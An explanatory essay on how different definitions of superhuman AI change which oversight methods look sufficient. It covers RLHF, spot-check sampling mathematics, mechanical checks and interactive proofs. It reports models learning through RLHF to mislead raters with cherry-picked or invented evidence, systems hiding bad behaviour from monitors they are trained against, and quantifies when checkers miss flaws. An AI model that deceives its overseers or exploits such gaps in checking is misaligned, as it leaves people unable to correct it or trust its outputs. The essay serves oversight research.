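# How definitions of superhuman AI affect which oversight methods look sufficient

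## What oversight is, and why the meaning of "superhuman" matters

Oversight of an AI system means judging whether its output is acceptable and acting on that judgement by approving the output, correcting it, stopping the system or retraining it. The overseer can be a person, a team, or another AI system that people have reason to trust. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and AI companies base their safety plans on it. Much of the research addresses the problem that AI systems may become better at their work than the people who check them, as they already are in some fields. Researchers call such systems "superhuman" and propose methods for supervising them. But the word covers everything from a system slightly better than one good specialist to a system far better than any human institution, and a method that works for the first may be useless for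 the second.

### Training on people's judgements

Oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) puts it. This is easiest to see in training. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. This makes it fluent, but its answers are often unhelpful or untruthful. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns from scores given to its answers, and those scores are based on people's preferences.

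Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked the method out on Atari games and simulated robots. A contractor watched two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each clip a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

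exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises that to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices, while the robot's controller learns to act in ways that score highly. Because the reward model's scores replace the contractor's judgements most of the time, people had to judge less than 1% of the robot's behaviour, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach it a backflip.

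Few people could make a simulated robot do a backflip by controlling its joints, but almost anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks like this, where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. So RLHF has always allowed for systems that surpass their overseers in one way, by performing the task better, as long as the overseers can still tell good performance from bad.

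In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at the AI company OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts. They trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without this training. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in general. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting far from its starting point, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats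 this constraint as part of the method.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) states that the safety case for training AI on human ratings assumes both that raters recognise good performance and that the reward model represents the raters faithfully. Many developers now have an AI system do some of the rating, using rules written by people. This makes ratings cheaper, but someone still has to judge whether the AI rater applies the rules correctly.

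Oversight has two jobs. It supplies a training signal, and it catches bad outputs once the system is in use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the plan of the AI company Google DeepMind, relies on both. Good training should produce a system that does what its developers intend, and monitoring should limit the damage if it does not. When a monitor misses a bad output, that one output gets through, whereas a consistent mistake in the training signal teaches the system to keep behaving badly. The two jobs can also conflict. Shah and colleagues warn that developers who train a system against its own monitor may teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it, so they may prefer to keep the monitor out of training.

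### When the overseer is the weaker party

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that one answer in ten was random. Random errors do little lasting harm, since they average out over thousands of comparisons. Systematic errors are more serious, because the reward model learns them and training then pushes the system towards them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported an early sign of this. After 60,000 comparisons, its summarising model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. The raters liked the results very much, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the model was exploiting simple rules of thumb the raters relied on.

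Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished whether an answer is correct, whether a human rater approves it, and what score it gets from the proxy used in training, and compared models before and after ordinary RLHF. In one task, raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right, with the model arguing for one of them. In the other, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Approval of the programs rose by 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On the reading task, with a reward model built for it, raters accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Their overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than chance on a two-way choice. The trained models had become better at cherry-picking or inventing evidence,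 and their faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for.

These were small models, far from superhuman on any definition. People without a time limit had supplied the correct answers for the reading task and written the tests for the programs. The raters' lack of time was enough on its own to make their approval a poor guide to correctness.

Overseers may also lack the ability to do the work themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each typically a day's work or less for a world expert in the right specialty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any single physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems, so an overseer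 working alone could not have judged most of the answers by redoing the work. The answers could still be checked because each problem ended in a number to compare, which is as easy as checking gets in research. Even so, after the final runs, two problems turned out to leave a convention open, and the answer key had to allow for more than one choice. Chandra and colleagues also limit their claim to concrete calculation, which they distinguish from constructing theories and choosing which questions to ask of them. They hold that physics research still needs human experts in the loop.

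Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision accurate when the supervised system outperforms its overseer. The term originally described overseers who were short of time. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a user could tell exactly how well an office-cleaning robot had done by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training run. The robot therefore learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which gives it an incentive to hide the mess. This example doesn't involve a robot with superior ability. By 2022 the emphasis had shifted to overseers who are short of skill. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand".

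The older problem of having too much output to review remains. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026. "Led" here means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result, and a person can approve work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues also know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses in production any of the methods that researchers have designed for overseeing output that experts cannot understand.

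### Two standards of "sufficient"

Whether an oversight method is good enough depends on what one asks of it, and the literature asks for two quite different things.

The practical standard for oversight is how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard and adds that oversight must work within economic limits. A method is then sufficient if it catches enough of the serious errors at a cost its users can afford. How good the overseer must be therefore depends on how often the system makes such errors. Suppose a system makes a serious error in one document out of 100 and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, so one document in 500 goes out with a serious error. Suppose a more capable successor makes a serious error in one document out of 1,000, but its errors are so subtle that the same reviewers catch only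 20%. One document in 1,250 then goes out with a serious error. The arrangement has improved by the practical standard, even though the reviewers catch a much smaller share of the errors.

The ideal standard, from Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is that feedback on an output should be as good as that of a person who understood all of the AI system's reasons for producing it and had "unlimited ability to reflect" on the right decision. Oversight of the imaginary successor falls far short of this because its reviewers miss four in five serious errors. The standard makes no allowance for cost or for how rare the errors are.

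The ideal standard is so demanding because Shah and colleagues are worried about a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though it has the information to know they are wrong. The arithmetic above leaves this case out, since it treats errors as accidents of roughly equal weight. A low error rate last year is weak evidence about such a system, particularly if the system can fool the people who measured the rate. Where a single miss could do catastrophic damage, catching "enough of the serious errors" means catching very nearly all of them, so the practical standard moves close to the ideal one. For much ordinary work, a miss would do less damage, and the practical standard seems reasonable. It is also easier to test, because harms eventually show up, whereas testing the ideal standard would require a perfectly informed judge, whom nobody can hire.

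### What the word "superhuman" leaves open

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) opens by stating that scalable oversight protocols aim to let people "accurately supervise superhuman AI". Claims of this form are common. The thesis to test is that "method M can supervise superhuman AI" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the group the AI is compared with, the breadth of tasks at which it is better, and the size of its advantage. They must also specify which of the two standards "supervise" refers to.

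The experiments above give the thesis some support. In the study by Wen and colleagues, human raters failed to oversee models that were not superhuman. GPT-6 Astra may well calculate better than the best physicists, yet comparing final numbers was still a workable way to check it, except on two loosely specified problems. So the label "superhuman" alone does not predict whether oversight will hold.

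A supporter of an oversight method might reply that it works against any kind of advantage, but a single kind that defeats the method would refute that claim. The vagueness of "superhuman" also can't be dismissed on the grounds that all ordinary words are vague. "Tall" is unclear only for people of middling height, but with "superhuman" the verdict on a method may differ between two central cases. A method that earned the same verdict under every definition of "superhuman" would count against the thesis that the definition matters. A program that checks mathematical proofs is an obvious candidate, because whether the steps are valid doesn't depend on how clever the proof's author is.

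Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages. If a contract to build a power station runs to 4,000 pages, and a lawyer reads 20 pages an hour with full attention, one reading takes 200 hours. Reading one such draft for each of the 33,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used would take 6.6 million hours, or a year's work for about 3,300 lawyers. Shah and colleagues propose training a second AI system to find flaws, so that a person need only look at the few lines it points to. How much that helps depends on what the drafting system does better than people.

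If the AI equals the best lawyer (peak-human, for short), a good lawyer can understand any page but doesn't have time to check them all. Sampling pages and using the flaw-finder both help, but some errors can't be seen on any single page. For example, a definition on page 40 may make a guarantee on page 2,900 worthless.

If the AI equals a firm together with its tax and engineering advisers (expert-ensemble), no individual can judge the document alone. For example, a penalty clause may depend on both how a turbine loses output with age and how the tax authority treats the payment. The client could still assemble a team of the same quality, at great expense, but its members would have to find the errors that no single specialist would catch.

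If a system excels only at drafting (narrow-domain superhuman), the engineers and tax advisers can still judge whether the turbine figures are right and whether the deal makes sense. But nobody can fully judge the wording, and skilled wording can make a bad term read like a harmless one.

A broadly beyond-human system is far better than any human at everything, so no law firm could be hired to check its work. The flaw-finder may point to the right three lines and explain what is wrong with them, but even the best lawyers may be unable to tell whether the explanation is true.

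## Four definitions of superhuman AI

A full definition of "superhuman" has to specify the comparison group, the breadth of tasks, the margin by which the AI must outperform that group, and the resources each side may use. These resources are time, tools, and the number of people or copies of the AI. Most published definitions specify only two or three of the four elements.

Written as a condition on scores, an AI system is superhuman relative to a group if

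A(t) ≥ H(t) + m for every task t in T.

T is the set of tasks and m is the margin. A(t) and H(t) are the AI's and the group's scores on task t, each with the resources it may use. If m is zero, a tie is enough. Many authors soften "every task" to "most tasks" or "virtually all tasks".

Most of the confusion comes from H(t). If the group is "humans", H(t) could be the score of the median person, one exceptional person who attempts every task, the best person at task t, or the best team people could assemble for that task.

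*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses a set of games and counts an AI as superhuman if it outperforms the human player in at least one game and the human outperforms it in none. The definition also requires that human experts not judge the AI's strategy in any game to be below average, because "outperforming" has no clear meaning in games where one player's gain need not be another's loss. This makes the definition depend on experts' ability to judge the AI's strategy, which they may be unable to do if the AI is much stronger than they are.

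The four terms from the contract example set the condition as follows. None of them fixes the resources.

| Term | Comparison group | Breadth | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak-human | The best individual at each task | Whatever tasks the claim names | None or slight |
| Expert-ensemble | A coordinated team with the best specialist for every part | Work that such a team could take on | None required |
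| Narrow-domain superhuman | Every person in the field | One bounded field | Any |
| Broadly beyond-human | People and their institutions | Nearly all cognitive work | Large |

### Peak-human: the best individuals

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, grades AI systems separately by performance and generality. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Level 4, "Exceptional", requires a system to reach "at least 99th percentile of skilled adults". Level 5, "Superhuman", requires a system that "outperforms 100% of humans". Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", and some later papers still use that name.

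The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so Morris and colleagues would compare an AI's English prose only with that of people fluent in English. This sets a much higher bar than a comparison with the whole population, in which almost any working chemist would be in the top 1% at chemistry.

Levels 4 and 5 are adjacent on the scale but very different for an overseer. In a profession with a million members, 10,000 people are at or above the 99th percentile, so an overseer checking a system that has just reached Level 4 can choose among thousands of people who do the work better than it does. An overseer checking a Level 5 system has no such people to choose from. Only Level 5 matches the term "peak-human", which means performing each task at or slightly above the level of the best individuals.

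The readings can differ widely. Suppose tests in law, chemistry and programming are each worth 100 marks. The best generalist is the person with the highest average across the three.

| | Law | Chemistry | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist in each field (three people) | 90 | 92 | 94 | 92 |
| 99th percentile of practitioners | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Best generalist (one person) | 75 | 72 | 74 | 73.7 |
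| All-round AI | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Legal AI | 98 | 60 | 55 | 71 |

The all-round AI passes the percentile test in every field, and its average beats that of every living person by more than 11 points. Its developer could truthfully call it "better than 99% of professionals at everything" and "more capable overall than any human". Yet three people between them outperform it in every field: the best lawyer by 5 points, the best chemist by 7 and the best programmer by 9. It is therefore a Level 4 system on these tests.

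Morris and colleagues call a general system at Level 5 "Artificial Superintelligence", although the level sets no minimum margin over the best humans. A system that scored 91, 93 and 95 on the three tests would qualify on those tasks. The best specialists could probably follow its work about as easily as that of a slightly better colleague, which is not what most people imagine when they hear "superintelligence".

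Morris and colleagues don't specify the set of tasks or the share of them that a system must master, though they expect the share to be very high but probably not 100%. They also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for instance, they would rather compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. This choice also matters for oversight, because an AI that outperforms every unaided lawyer may still be worse than a lawyer with a good AI assistant, and that lawyer might be able to oversee it.

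### Expert-ensemble: a coordinated team

On a purely legal question, a team of specialists does no better than its lawyer, unless the other members catch a mistake. The team has a greater advantage in work that crosses fields. Suppose a side can win a patent dispute over a computer-controlled chemical process only by correctly answering one question each in law, chemistry and programming. If the test scores are treated as independent probabilities of a correct answer, the team of specialists has a 78% chance of answering all three correctly (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.94). The all-round AI has a 61% chance (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), and the best generalist has a 40% chance (0.75 × 0.72 × 0.74).

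The all-round AI therefore outperforms every individual on the dispute as a whole, which meets the wording of Level 5, but it loses to an individual on each of the three questions taken separately. Whether it counts as peak-human depends on how finely one divides the work into tasks, so a developer who reports results on whole projects will reach "superhuman" sooner than one who reports results on parts of projects.

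The team's lead also depends on how well its members work together. If the lawyer passes findings to the chemist and the chemist passes findings to the programmer, the team falls behind the AI when each of the two handovers fails more than about one time in nine. The expert-ensemble definition specifies a coordinated team because a badly run committee of the same people would be much easier for an AI to surpass.

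Published descriptions of this level often treat the AI itself as a group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), discusses "collective superintelligence", in which many separate minds communicate and coordinate so well that together they are far more capable than any one of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats the definition he first gave in 2024, in which the AI model is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything a person can do at a computer, with more skill than the most capable people, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, which can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people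 do, and some may have extra training for particular jobs.

A group of AI copies does not automatically match a group of the best specialists. For example, none of a million copies of the all-round AI would score above 85 in law. Amodei's country would reach the expert-ensemble level because each copy is already better than the best people in most fields. If the copies also collaborate well, the country should exceed that level considerably.

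OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) says it is conceivable that within a decade AI will surpass experts in most fields and do "as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations". This compares AI's skill with that of an expert, not necessarily the best one, and only its output with that of a large group of people. A system could match a corporation's output by doing a great deal of good routine work and still fall short of the firm's best engineers on the few decisions that matter most. So OpenAI's wording is compatible with the expert-ensemble level but doesn't require it.

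The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines a "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" as one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Unlike most definitions, this one also specifies the resources available to the system. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the system must be able to automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. It must be able to do any tenth of them at once with half of the country's AI computing power.

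An AI system that equals the top expert in every field would be unlike any person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, allows that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence even if it were no better than the experts in any single field. People could still match it, but only by bringing in a different expert for each part of its work.

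### Narrow-domain superhuman: one bounded field

Morris and colleagues place a system at Level 5 in a narrow sense if it outperforms everyone at "a clearly scoped task or set of tasks". Their examples are the chess program Stockfish, the game-playing system AlphaZero, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than the world's top scientists. None of these systems has any special ability outside its field.

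The legal AI in the example fits this definition. Nobody matches its score of 98 in law, but it is mediocre at chemistry and programming, and its average of 71 is below that of the best generalist. On its own, it would win the patent dispute only 32% of the time. Working with the human chemist and programmer, it would win 85% of the time, more often than the all-human team. The chemist and programmer can check everything except the legal work.

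Real systems rarely fit neatly into "narrow" or "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead use several levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) counts five, ordered by the number and diversity of tasks a system masters, and says the two researchers introduced them because they objected to Morris and colleagues treating generality as an either-or property. A finer scale helps classify a system that excels at, say, law, accounting and tax, but nothing else.

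Another problem is that a general system's rating gives the minimum level it achieves over most tasks. Morris and colleagues note that a general system at Level 2, which only has to match the median skilled adult, may be superhuman at some tasks. If the legal AI were rated as a general system, its results in chemistry and programming would hold the rating down, and the rating would not show how capable it is at law. An overseer needs to know which tasks the system is strongest at, because its mistakes are hardest to see there. For this reason, Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish each model's full mix of levels across tasks.

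Other writers use "narrow" differently. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the phrase "narrowly superhuman" popular among researchers. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) applies it to models that are, or have the potential to be, superhuman at a particular task. Cotra's main example was the language model GPT-3, which had absorbed so much medical text that it might be able to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. This compares GPT-3 with ordinary internet users, not the best doctors. Cotra explicitly noted that GPT-3 was better than only some people at giving advice or writing stories, while AlphaGo Zero plays the board game Go better than any person.

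One reader objected that GPT-3 was not narrow by this standard, since it had more knowledge than the average person about almost everything. The objection is right, because GPT-3's potential advantage was broad, though it could outperform only a limited set of people. Cotra agreed that the framing was awkward and had considered "partially superhuman" instead. A method that worked on Cotra's models would be promising for overseeing AI with more knowledge than a layperson, but it would not have been tested on a system like AlphaGo Zero, which no human expert can match.

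Companies also argue that limiting a system to one field makes it safer. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) sets out Microsoft AI's aim of building "domain specific superintelligences", which he expects to be easier to align and contain than a system that outperforms everyone at everything. His main example is medical diagnosis. Of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes to challenge its readers, Microsoft's system diagnosed 85% correctly, compared with about 20% for doctors. The doctors in the study worked without colleagues or textbooks, so the result supports "better than an unaided doctor" more directly than "better than a hospital department".

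Suleyman describes "medical superintelligence" as expert-level performance across the full range of diagnostics, which is a lower bar than the name suggests. His fields are also not all bounded. Besides medicine, he proposes clean energy, which includes materials, manufacturing and perhaps fusion, and an AI companion that helps people learn, work and cope with daily life. The safety argument depends on people outside a field being able to catch what goes wrong inside it, which doesn't work for a companion whose field is all of life, because everyone is inside it.

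### Broadly beyond-human: a large margin at nearly everything

Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence covers any mind whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of people in "virtually all domains of interest". It requires both a large margin over humans and breadth, as later definitions do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defines superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and "steering", which means bringing about chosen outcomes. The definition applies only to problems where people leave substantial room for improvement. This limit is sensible because some tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses, leave little room to outperform a careful person.

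The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, was about AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. Senator Sanders's office (2026) later quoted the call in a draft bill on AI data centres.

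"All humans" can mean each human separately or all of them working together. Under the first, weaker reading, a system could count as superintelligent even if a large research institute were still better than it at most things and could oversee it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) rules out that reading by requiring intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can perform.

Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. A group that large is about the size of a research field or a large corporation. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without a cutoff date, the standard would keep rising, because people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, the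 experts could spend the decade building an ASI and let it solve the problem.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They rejected it partly because people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile. The definition is still informative for oversight, because if adding people doesn't improve the system's results, reviewers are not catching many errors that it would have missed. Reviewers might still notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

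The AI Futures Project bases its margin for ASI on how far the best person in a field is ahead of the median professional. In nearly every kind of cognitive work, an ASI must be ahead of the best person by twice that distance. Ordinary test scores can't measure this margin. If the median lawyer in the example scores 60 out of 100 and the best scores 90, an ASI would need to score 150. The project avoids this ceiling by measuring in standard deviations instead of marks. It also bases the "median professional" on an imaginary population in which everyone who took the American SAT exam trained for the job. Otherwise the bar would depend on how large and selective each profession is.

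Lawmakers have used "superintelligence" for a much lower bar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill by Sanders and Casar that has not become law, would prohibit AI systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a wide variety of fields, and any system that developers could easily modify to reach this level. Their summary of the bill doesn't require AI to exceed humans by any margin, and the humans could be average ones. The all-round AI would easily fall under the ban, and a system that only matched the median professional might too.

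A separate clause in the bill covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This clause defines superintelligence by what it could do to people rather than by comparing scores, so it could apply to a system with quite uneven abilities. A system superhuman at hacking and persuasion might be dangerous enough to qualify without knowing any chemistry. A low bar and a clause about consequences may be reasonable for a ban, since lawmakers would want to act before a system far beyond human ability exists. But an oversight method that works on the weakest system the bill covers may fail completely on the system that Bostrom defined. *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an order issued in September 2026, made the word even vaguer by renaming AI "Super Intelligence" while keeping AI's legal definition.

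### Speed and number of copies

An AI system can outperform people without doing any single thing better than they do. Bostrom counts a human-like mind on much faster hardware as a simple form of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues list advantages that computers gain as they become more powerful, including faster thinking, faster reading and a larger working memory. Perhaps the most important is exact copying. Educating another expert lawyer takes years, but a developer can copy a trained AI along with everything it has learned.

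Amodei expects his "geniuses" to absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 10 times human speed, a million copies would do ten million person-years of thinking in one calendar year. If the expert group that Genewein and colleagues describe has 20,000 members, it puts in 200,000 person-years over its decade, which the copies would match in about a week. They might still not get a better result, because some steps in research have to wait for earlier ones, and Amodei notes that the physical world or slow software may hold the copies back.

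Some definitions include speed. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* requires a "superhuman coder" to finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The same forecasters once defined a "superhuman AI researcher" by comparison with a project's best researchers, made 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. Their 2025 model keeps the name but only requires the system to match the productivity the project's researchers would have if each were as skilled as the best one. This lowers the required research labour by a factor of up to 900, so the same name refers to very different systems in the two forecasts.

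Speed and copying again give overseers too much output to review. Suppose 1,000 copies of a merely competent AI lawyer each draft 20 pages an hour, ten times as fast as a person who writes two. Together they produce 20,000 pages an hour. At the contract example's reading speed of 20 pages an hour, keeping up would take 1,000 human lawyers. Any competent lawyer could do the review, because the only difficulty is the volume.

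Under some conditions, though, making many attempts lets an AI solve problems that it usually fails to solve. If one attempt in 100 at a hard problem succeeds, 500 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of including a success. This only helps if something can pick out the right answer. A proof checker can do this for a mathematical proof, but there is no such checker for a legal strategy, and the 495 or so failures may look as convincing as the successes. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots, so their attempts are less independent than the calculation assumes.

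### Better than this overseer at this task

Research papers on oversight often use a relative definition, which compares a model with one overseer on the task at hand. Bowman and colleagues' 2022 description of scalable oversight allows this reading, because it concerns systems that may outperform "us" on most skills the task requires. Under this definition, a model is superhuman if it is better at the task than the person who has to check it, even if thousands of other people are better still.

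This is very useful in practice because researchers can test oversight methods on existing models. The all-round AI beats the best generalist by 10 points in law, 13 in chemistry and 11 in programming. A researcher can ask the generalist to oversee it, then have specialists check how well the oversight worked. For the legal AI, no lawyer could supply a reliable answer key. Success would show that the method works when an AI is 10 to 13 points ahead of its overseer, but not that it works when the AI is ahead of everyone or the gap is several times larger.

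The relative definition and the four absolute ones all compare how well people and AI systems do a task, but an overseer only has to judge the result, as with the robot's backflip. Cotra therefore mentions a stricter meaning of "narrowly superhuman", in which the model can outperform its trainers' evaluations as well as their demonstrations. When she wrote, she knew of no published work on aligning such a model. AlphaGo Zero probably meets the stricter standard, since in her view it makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. This does little harm in Go because the rules determine who has won.

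Law has no such referee. The legal AI's eight-point lead over the best lawyer measures skill at legal work and is a poor guide to how many of the AI's bad clauses the lawyer would catch.

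## Human spot-checks and mechanical checks

In a spot-check, a person inspects a sample of an AI system's outputs and uses the result to judge the rest. If the AI drafts contracts, for example, the value of a spot-check depends largely on how many of the bad clauses a lawyer would catch. A mechanical check uses a test, a proof checker or a measured outcome to determine whether an output is correct, without expert judgement. Mechanical checks can work across a much larger capability gap between the AI and its human overseers than spot-checks can, but only when people can state the goal of the work exactly.

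### How many checks it takes to find a flaw

Let ε be the share of outputs with a serious flaw, d the chance that a checker who looks at a flawed output recognises the flaw, and n the number of outputs the checker picks at random. A single check exposes a flaw with probability εd, because the checker must both pick a flawed output and notice what is wrong with it. If the checks are independent, the chance that all n find nothing is (1 − εd)^n, so the chance of catching at least one flaw is

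1 − (1 − εd)^n.

If one output in 100 has a serious flaw, the results are as follows.

| Chance of recognising a flaw (d) | Chance that 300 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93% | about 330 |
| 0.5 | 78% | about 600 |
| 0.05 | 14% | about 6,000 |
| 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

If a fraction ε of outputs are bad and a reviewer recognizes a bad output with probability d, it takes about 3/(εd) checks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, so halving d doubles the number of checks. If d is zero, reviewers catch no bad outputs even if they read every one.

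Catching one flaw is also much easier than removing them all. In a batch of 10,000 outputs with 100 flawed ones, 300 good checks catch two or three on average and leave about 97. Finding those two or three may be enough to show the developer that the system isn't ready for release, but removing them hardly improves the batch. Sampling works even less well when a single flaw is decisive. If one clause ruins the 4,000-page power station contract, a lawyer who reads 300 random pages has a 7.5% chance of even seeing the page it's on.

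A clean sample is hard to interpret because the inspection gives information only about the product εd. A system with flaws in 1% of its outputs, of which checkers recognise one in 20, looks the same as a system with flaws in 0.05% of its outputs and checkers who never miss. To tell them apart, the overseer needs a separate estimate of d. The overseer could plant known flaws and count how many the checkers find, but this measures d only for flaws that people can think of. Bodkin and colleagues describe a more ambitious proposal, oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's research process and sees whether the usual oversight catches it. The reliability of the estimate is then limited by how hard the AI tries.

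### What each definition does to d and to the workload

Peak-human AI leaves d fairly high, so the main change is in the volume of output. Sampling still works at high volume because the number of checks needed depends on εd and hardly at all on the size of the batch. About 330 good checks will probably expose a 1% flaw rate whether the batch contains ten thousand outputs or ten million. But 1% of ten million is 100,000 flawed outputs, and the checks would miss nearly all of them.

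At the expert-ensemble level, d varies with the type of flaw. Suppose half of the flaws lie within one field, where a specialist recognises 90% of them, and half arise where fields meet, where a specialist working alone recognises 5%. With a 1% flaw rate, 300 checks have a 76% chance of catching at least one flaw but only a 7% chance of catching a cross-field flaw. The reviewers would probably report a problem, fix it, and remain unaware of the cross-field flaws. A coordinated team could raise d for these flaws, but each check would then take several experts' time.

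If a system is superhuman only in a narrow domain, d stays high for flaws that show up outside that domain. For a flaw purely in the wording of the legal AI's contract, d may be close to zero even for the best lawyer, unless something such as an AI-written critique points it out.

With a broadly beyond-human system, d falls towards zero for any flaw subtle enough to escape the system itself, and for any flaw it has reason to hide. People couldn't measure how close to zero d gets, because they couldn't plant flaws that are as hard to detect. Some errors might still be obvious, so d need not be zero for every flaw.

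### Flaws that survive because checkers miss them

The formula holds only if the checks are independent and d stays the same. Any process that discards the outputs checkers object to changes d. If 100 outputs are flawed, 50 obviously (d = 0.9) and 50 subtly (d = 0.05), one full inspection removes 45 of the obvious flaws and two or three of the subtle ones. The average d among the remaining 52 or so is 0.13, down from 0.475, so a second inspection will find far fewer flaws than the first.

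Training does this more thoroughly because it changes what the system produces. The models Wen and colleagues studied learned to win approval for wrong answers simply because training rewarded approval.

Developers can cause the same problem by retrying. With ε = 1% and d = 0.9, checkers will find no flaws in a sample of 300 about 7% of the time by luck. If a developer makes ten changes that don't help and draws a new sample after each, there is about an even chance that at least one sample will appear flawless. Checkers may also share a blind spot. If the chance that nobody on the staff can see a certain kind of flaw is 20%, the chance of catching it never exceeds 80%, however many outputs they inspect.

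On some tasks, an overseer can guarantee a minimum d against any opponent. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model an AI with unlimited computing power that tries to convince a person with limited time. They count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the AI answers. One example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's test for matrix multiplication. The AI states that AB = C for two large matrices A and B. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so it passes ten rounds less than once in 1,000 times. These limits hold however capable the AI is, because it has to commit to C before the checker picks r.

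This is the best case for human checking of a far superior system, and it covers only tasks that come with such a test. Zhang and colleagues leave each application to supply the guarantee, and nobody has a guarantee for judging whether a contract is fair. Extra checks also make their protocol reject more true claims, because it rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. If a person wrongly fails a sound answer 2% of the time, 20 rounds reject about a third of true claims.

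### Auditing whether people still understand the work

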